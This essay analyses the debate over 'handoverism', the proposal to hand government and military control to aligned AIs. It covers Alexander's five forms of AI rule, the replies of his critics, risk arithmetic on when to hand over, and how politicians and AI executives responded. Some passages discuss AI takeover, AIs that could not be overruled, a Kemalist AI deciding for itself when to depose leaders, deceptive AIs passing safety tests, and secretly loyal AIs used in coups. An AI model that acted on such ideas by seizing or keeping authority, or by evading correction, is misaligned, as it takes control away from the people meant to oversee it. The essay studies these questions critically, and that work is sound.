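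An aligned AI might willingly return decisions to people. Some researchers expect that AIs put in charge during an emergency could do this once the emergency had passed, which is a good reason to keep parliaments and ministries in the meantime. But keeping them in name wouldn't be enough, because officials who only reviewed an AI's proposals, such as staff in a benefits office, would gradually lose the skill to do the work themselves.

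Plan A would make this problem severe. Someone who is 30 in 2040 would have been 23 when jobs in the scenario were disappearing fastest, and may never have run anything. If fewer than one adult in five has worked in recent years, a country might have hardly anyone who could operate its power grid, even if it had the legal right to take it over.

A government could pay spare human administrators to stay in practice, run essential services without the AI for a week each year, and let the AI's authority expire unless parliament renewed it. The better the AI governed, the more wasteful these precautions would look. Voters who had seen no serious mistake for 15 years might well support cutting the budget for the spare administrators, and would notice the loss only if they needed them again.

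### When to hand over

People who favour an eventual handover still have to decide when it should happen. Alexander argues that the risk from AI falls as people wait and work on alignment, but that the cumulative risk from everything else, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, grows.

As an illustration, suppose that handing over now carries a 10% risk of permanent disaster. Waiting ten years cuts this to 3%, but each year of waiting adds a 0.5% risk of disaster from other causes, which a good AI government would have prevented. The total risk of waiting is

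$$1 - 0.995^{10} \times 0.97 \approx 0.077,$$

or about 7.7%, so waiting is safer.

Handing over now becomes safer than waiting if the risk from other causes is higher than about 0.75% a year. At 1% a year, waiting carries a total risk of 12.3%.

Waiting can also become the riskier choice if the agreement that makes it possible breaks down. Suppose there is a 48% chance of a breakdown that leads to a rushed handover at the original 10% risk. The average risk of the handover is then 6.4% instead of 3%, and the total risk rises to 10.9%. In this example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance of a breakdown exceeds about one in three.

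A higher starting risk makes the case for waiting much stronger. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people. If handing over now carried a 50% risk and ten years of work still cut it to 3%, other dangers would have to exceed 6% a year to justify handing over now.

The calculation also treats the ten years as fixed. A government that waited could review new evidence every year and hand over sooner, later or never, whereas one that had irrevocably handed over could no longer act on what it learned. That flexibility is very valuable if researchers get better at telling trustworthy AIs from deceptive ones, but much less so if the AIs' ability to pass tests improves faster than researchers' ability to design them.

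## The dispute over handing control to AI

*AI 2040* ends with people deliberately putting aligned AIs in charge of military force. Few people outside AI safety had heard of such proposals until the autumn of 2026, when the idea became known as "handoverism" and gained a famous defender in Scott Alexander, who published the essay *Against Against Handover* in October. On 16 November, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley posted that everyone thinking about AI needed to learn the word (Parekh 2026, *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*). Nine days later, the chief executive of Anthropic publicly denied that he wanted people to surrender their free will.

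### Alexander's case

Alexander separates handoverism from successionism, though critics tend to lump the two together. Handoverists still put human interests first, but think aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests best. According to Parekh, Alexander finds this view plausible and says almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

He treats the state as a provider of services, which AI may take over like any others. If a country lets AI diagnose diseases because AI does it better than doctors, the country needs a special reason to keep humans in charge of assessing taxes or judging lawsuits.

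Supporters of handover often compare AI to self-driving cars, according to the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). They argue that once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. By the same reasoning, people would be foolish, and perhaps wrong, to keep control once AI had proved better at curing diseases and averting disasters.

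The argument works well for services with an agreed measure of success. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes and pensions that arrive on time, and the passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination. But people disagree about how to divide a budget between pensions and schools, and no record of good performance can show that an AI has the right answer.

Elections also provide a service by letting people remove a bad government without violence. An AI government can't provide that service unless people can dismiss it.

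### Five forms of AI rule

Alexander describes five forms that AI rule might take, which the table lists in his order. In every row but the last, the entries for what the AI controls and what humans keep are inferred from the political model that the form is named after.

| Form | Model behind the name | What the AI controls | What humans keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | The Turkish army, which saw itself as guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 | Whether politicians have broken the basic rules, and what happens if they have | Elections, laws and budgets, until the AI sees a breach |
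| President Claude | A head of government, with Anthropic's AI model in the job | Day-to-day government | Parliament and courts, and perhaps the next election |
| Parliament of Angels | A legislature with benevolent AIs as its members | Laws and budgets | Perhaps a say in which AIs sit and whom they represent |
| Night Watchman | The minimal state of political philosophy, which protects people from violence, theft and fraud | The use of force | Almost everything else, including the freedom to make mistakes |
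| God | An all-powerful and benevolent ruler | Everything | Whatever the AI thinks they should have |

The five forms would treat a country's budget differently. A Kemalist AI would let parliament pass any budget that didn't fund a coup. President Claude would propose the budget and spend the money. The angels would vote on it, the Night Watchman would ignore it, and God might abolish budgets altogether.

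How much the AI does is a poor guide to how hard its rule would be to end. President Claude would be busy every day, but voters might be able to replace it after four years. The Night Watchman might do nothing for decades, yet nobody could overrule it because it would have all the weapons. The Kemalist AI would also be hard to overrule, though less so, because it would decide for itself when a constitutional amendment was really an attack on the constitution. Turkey's generals similarly decided for themselves when the republic was in danger.

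Alexander seems to like the fifth form best. In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes him as saying that if people build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. People could tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

A fully aligned AI might give most of its power back if it concluded that people value running their own affairs. People would then govern themselves, but only with its permission. If it concluded the opposite, they would have no way to appeal. The case for handing over control therefore depends almost entirely on the condition that people first satisfy themselves that the AI is aligned, and current tests don't come close to justifying that confidence. Alexander's "we" also doesn't specify who has to be satisfied. A company's safety team might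 be convinced long before most of the world's voters had heard of the plan.

### Teslo on consent

Teslo opens her reply with a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He told her that permanent rule by an AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everyone dying. She was struck by how casually he said it.

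She thinks the promised utopia looks much closer to a dystopia, mainly because handover leaves no clear role for democracy. People would be well looked after, but others would decide the direction of their civilisation, and she can't see where most people would get to consent to this. She also doubts that people would still be useful to one another.

A supporter of handover could propose holding a referendum first, which would be far better than letting a few companies decide but wouldn't fully meet the objection. If voters approved an irrevocable handover in 2040, by 2100 nobody under 78 would have had a vote. Constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, but later generations can amend a constitution or, if necessary, overthrow it. Consent that people can never withdraw is therefore a weak basis for a government meant to last for centuries. A handover that expired every ten years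 unless voters renewed it would be much better, provided people could still run the country without the AI.

Teslo admits that she doesn't know whether any of this will happen, and that people who build a technology often predict its effects badly. She wants outsiders to join the argument because the people closest to AI sincerely believe in the scenario.

### Zhou on striving

The writer Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, doesn't want an AI utopia even if it works. He watched a friend who had never speedrun Pokémon Blue get a world record after a couple of days by asking Claude to improve a computer-assisted run of the game. He increasingly hears the same AI voice in conference talks, emails and articles by people who used to have their own. He thinks the only future worth building is one in which people can perfect themselves rather than have a machine solve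 their problems.

Zhou also has a political argument:

1. No complex mind is a single will. A person, a group or an AI is a coalition of wills that compete for control.
2. Nobody therefore has one coherent set of deeper wishes that an AI could work out and carry out for them.
3. Conflict among these wills is often productive, and no settlement can satisfy all of them.
4. A permanent peace therefore creates permanent losers, who are right to reject it.
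5. So nobody, human or machine, should have absolute power.

This is a direct attack on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they were wiser. Yudkowsky's AI was supposed to hold back where people's wishes conflicted, but if Zhou is right, they conflict almost everywhere. The argument applies much less to a Night Watchman, which would leave people free to disagree about nearly everything. Even then, someone who wanted to change the watchman's rules would never get their way.

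Zhou's complaint about striving concerns what AI can do rather than who governs, since a democratic country could also have machines that write better songs and set better records than any of its citizens. Its voters could still decide to keep some activities for humans, as sports federations ban motors from bicycle races. Under an AI whose control could not be revoked, they could do this only if the AI agreed.

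Zhou writes as an expectant father with no expertise in AI who wants his refusal on record: "I do not consent."

### Ball's silent consensus

In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said the AI industry has largely accepted that AI will surpass human intelligence and take increasing control of governments and companies. He thinks people in the industry accept this because they believe it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged his audience to reject the idea (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

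Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website on 18 November, noting that the views were his own and not necessarily the company's. His team's work starts from a related problem, which he described in August in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026): how to restructure a free society so that it preserves individual rights and agency. He began with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" would be enough to stop the spread of power. That doubt applies equally to a law that lets parliament switch off an AI on which the whole country depends.

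The belief that an AI takeover is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. If 1,000 researchers each think that somebody else will build the AI that takes over, each may see little point in quitting, even if all of them would prefer that nobody built it. Teslo told The New York Times that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

There is also an argument for the belief. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied to her that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that for decades the most successful organisations have been those that gave more of themselves to machines. This is some evidence that competition favours delegation, but not that competition must end with AI having final authority, because companies that relied heavily on computers could still replace those computers.

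### Is there any stable alternative?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz dislikes handover but thinks its opponents haven't offered anything better. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or too unstable to last. He accuses most AI companies of having no plan beyond saying pleasant things about democracy and hoping that they, or wiser AIs, will think of something.

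If one group controls superintelligence, it can rule everyone else. If many groups control it, each has a reason to let its AI act faster and with less supervision than its rivals' AIs. People who insist on approving every important decision may lose to rivals who don't, or end up approving proposals they can't understand.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using AI to monitor and control other AI, and keeping aligned AIs far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become able to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises Barak for admitting that the world isn't on course to do this. The proposal also needs a limit on the speed of AI progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce.

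Parekh prefers billions of AIs working for eight billion people to one or two AIs in charge. This would avoid a single ruler, but something would still have to stop the few owners who wanted to use their AIs to make a plague. That could be a human police force, which would need better AI than the criminals have, or the Night Watchman, an AI that nobody can overrule.

Mowshowitz's challenge is fair to companies that promise human control without describing it. But it holds the alternatives to a higher standard than handing control to AI, which nobody has shown to be stable either. An AI government might split into factions, drift from its original goals or build a successor that doesn't share them. An arrangement can also be useful without lasting forever. Twenty years of unstable human control, for example, could give researchers time to learn whether an AI deserves trust.

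His question also makes the choice look more all-or-nothing than it is. People can let AI run the electricity grid and still keep it out of the army. Mowshowitz knows this, since he mocks the idea that letting AI make some decisions is shocking while his own AI agent writes code.

### The case for not building it

The simplest argument against building superintelligence is that it could cause human extinction. MIRI expects this outcome if researchers build it with anything like their current understanding and methods. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, who suggested 10% within 20 years as a reasonable figure to give governments but said in 2024 that he personally thought the risk was above 50%. Someone who believes either figure can oppose building superintelligence without deciding what it should be allowed to govern.

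MIRI thinks an aggressive enough policy response could prevent the catastrophe. A draft treaty published by MIRI researchers in November 2025 would restrict the largest training runs, require monitoring of even fairly small groups of advanced chips, and ban research that would make superintelligence easier to build. A shorter public statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable and there was strong public support for building it. Requiring public support would give Teslo much of what she asks for.

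A ban would also be hard to keep stable, because better methods reduce the number of chips needed to train an AI. Suppose training a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips this year, and the number halves every year. After ten years, about 100 would be enough, and inspectors would have to watch office buildings as well as large datacentres. The draft treaty therefore covers research too, but controlling what scientists may study is harder and more intrusive than counting chips. A ban would also delay any cures that only superintelligence could find.

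Even so, if governments notice in time that the ban is failing, they can still prevent a permanent disaster, which they couldn't do after an irrevocable handover to the wrong AI.

Not everyone who wants a pause opposes an eventual handover. Scott Alexander supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". It advises employees who think their company is building something that might end the world to quit and warn everyone. Alexander objects to making this the main strategy, partly because he wants the more careful companies to stay ahead if governments never agree to a pause. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

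### Would AI rule be safer than rule by its owners?

Some defenders of handover fear the people who control AI more than they fear the AI. They argue that if an obedient superintelligence would let a dozen people rule the world, it is safer to build one that rules by itself and serves everybody.

The fear of a small group is reasonable. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three ways AI could help someone seize a country without the soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate:

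- A head of state could fill the army and the civil service with AIs that are openly loyal to the leader instead of the law.
- A company's chief executive could train AIs to be secretly loyal, and these could pass the loyalty on to the models they help to build.
- A few people could have the only access to the most capable AI and use it to plan, persuade and break into computer systems.

AI may undermine democracy without anyone staging a coup. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which AGI concentrates the global economy so much that democratic institutions break. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) goes further, arguing that a world dominated by a few companies' models is authoritarian in structure, whatever the people in charge intend.

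It is harder to judge whether a human dictator would be worse than an AI. Davidson compared the two in rough notes titled *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025). Today's models are in some ways kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, and developers can choose what to reward in training, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty. But seizing power is itself evidence about the character of whoever does it. If an AI took over against human wishes, its training would have gone badly wrong, and a person who seized power would probably be unusually ruthless.

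Davidson was comparing two kinds of seizure, so his notes don't show that a voluntary handover would be a good idea. The answer also depends on what people would otherwise have. Suppose rule by an aligned AI is worth 80, rule by a misaligned one is worth nothing, a human dictatorship is worth 30 and a working democracy is worth 70. If dictatorship is the only alternative, handing over is better once the chance that the AI is aligned exceeds 37.5%. If people have a democracy with a 23% risk of turning into a dictatorship, to borrow nonplus's guess about a small group gaining control, the alternative is worth

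$$0.77 \times 70 + 0.23 \times 30 \approx 61,$$

and the chance that the AI is aligned has to exceed about 76%. Arguments for handover that mention only the dictator leave out most of this difference.

The calculation still overstates the case for handing control to AI, because somebody has to build the AI and decide what counts as aligned. If a small group does this, the handover may make that group's opinions permanent. If the AI is secretly loyal to a person or group, the handover is a coup, even though it appears to benefit humanity.

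Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, has a similar worry about the companies that hope to use their lead well. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares Alexander's thoughtful case for letting careful companies stay ahead with a cruder call for American dominance. He thinks the two plans are almost the same, because in both, the people who consider themselves the good guys race to build dangerous AI before the bad guys do. He attributes this to a shift among AI thinkers in the San Francisco area from building large coalitions to trusting small ones.

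AI can be used against coups with much less authority than a handover would give it. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AIs to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, to let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and to give several institutions access to the most capable systems. An AI soldier can refuse to fire on a parliament without having authority over anyone, whereas a Kemalist AI would need a great deal of authority to remove a president. The AI may misjudge which orders are illegal, and a leader may be able to replace it with a more obedient model, but a country can usually survive a wrongful refusal more easily than a wrongful coup.

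### What Anthropic's leaders believe

The argument became a public quarrel on 25 November, when Mills reported that top AI executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions said some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit and described the company's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

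She listed several public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive:

- In February 2026, he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.
- The same month, he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In November 2024, he said AI systems might run laboratories and give orders to human researchers.
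- In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a possible economy in which AIs hand out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans.

He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a mixed view of letting it complete specific tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. Amodei also thought there might have to be limits on using AI too autonomously to build its successors, and that some uses might have to slow down or stop while people adapted to job losses. Castro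 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes".

Most of the earlier remarks fit this distinction, since a machine that performs surgery or runs a laboratory isn't governing a country. The passage about the economy fits less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of government. *Machines of Loving Grace* presents this as only one possibility and suggests that human values could guide the AIs' decisions. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, acknowledges that uncertainty but objects that the arrangement would make AIs parents who reward or punish their human children. Amodei didn't address his previous remarks in his denial, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*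 (2026).

Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts the disavowal mainly because he thinks that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's own writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. One co-founder, Tom Brown, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Williams also argues that handoverism is mainstream in the effective altruism movement, which is very influential at Anthropic. That makes it more likely that some of Amodei's colleagues hold the view, but it is weak evidence about Amodei himself.

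Mowshowitz disagrees with Williams. He thinks the denial matches everything he has seen Amodei say in public, and doubts that the slide, from a 2023 presentation, went through full corporate approval. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that even if Amodei sincerely wants democratic control, nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people. Lovely thinks voters would refuse if asked.

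Someone can believe that AI government would be terrible and still think the world is heading towards it. Amodei's denial shows what he publicly endorses, but it gives little information about what he expects, or about which decisions Anthropic would refuse to automate if a competitor automated them first.

### What competitors say about one another

| Person | Public position | Source |
|---|---|---|
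| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Opposes AI governance and has mixed views on automating specific tasks | Constantin |
| Tom Brown, Anthropic | Expects a "handoff" | Parekh |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Wants people to have agency over the future | Mills |
| Dean Ball, OpenAI | Rejects the view that AI must sideline people, speaking for himself | The Harvard Crimson |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | Says nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI | Mills |
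| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Sided with Amodei against rivals' slogans | Constantin |
| Elon Musk | Expects humans to become "like pet Labradors" | Mills |

These people compete for customers, employees and investors, and the quarrel broke out within days of Anthropic's stock market debut. Amodei accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" when they repeat phrases like "human control". Mowshowitz thinks the criticism in Mills's report comes largely from OpenAI. Mills found that some AI leaders dislike talk of handing decisions to AI because they fear it will feed the public backlash against the technology. That fear would give even someone who expected a handover a reason to stop talking about it.

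A company can easily say that people should stay in control. The statement would mean more if the company named decisions it would never give to AI, explained how outsiders could check, and kept to the list when this slowed it down. OpenAI and Anthropic differ less in their observable conduct than in their slogans. Both are rapidly handing research work to AI agents, and people still make the major decisions at both.

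### How many people want a handover?

The most widely repeated estimate is Teslo's guess that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs holds some version of the view, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them. She based this on conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco, and the people who talk to a newcomer about the end of human rule may not be typical. Ball told Mills that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, adding that only some of those people think it is good. Williams cites Teslo's number, so his article doesn't independently confirm it.

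"Some version" could cover very different views. In a group of 100 people, five might want a godlike AI ruler, ten might want AI to guard nuclear weapons, and 20 might hate the idea of handover but expect it anyway. A journalist could then report that 35% support handover, when only 15% want anything like it. A useful survey would have separate questions about what people expect and what they want.

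Williams calls handover extremely unpopular with the general public. That may well be true, but most polls ask about something else:

- The Pew Research Center asked Americans in June 2025 whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned and only 10% were more excited.
- The Future of Life Institute reported in October 2025 that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for such restrictions.
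- IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries in 2021 how they would feel about having fewer members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. In Europe 51% were in favour, including 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents were against. In China 75% were in favour, and in the United States 60% were opposed.

Pew measured worry about AI in daily life, but people can have that worry and still want an AI to replace a corrupt minister. The Spanish survey is more relevant, and its results are surprisingly favourable to AI. But it predates ChatGPT, and some respondents were probably expressing contempt for their politicians. Giving an AI some seats in a parliament is also very different from giving it power that nobody can take back. Adding the words "and no future government could reverse this" to the question would probably change the answers a lot.

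### Governments on human control

Politicians have started to take the popular side. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios in November that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

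"Always" would rule out every irrevocable handover, including one that voters had approved. "Control" is less clear. A government could claim to have control even if its officials approved thousands of AI decisions a day without reading them, or if it had the legal right to switch off a system but couldn't do without it. To exclude these cases, an agreement would have to require countries to keep the staff and equipment to govern without AI, and to prove from time to time that they could.

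In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment, agreeing that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Putting AIs in charge of the missiles, as in Alexander's account of Plan A, would mean abandoning that commitment.
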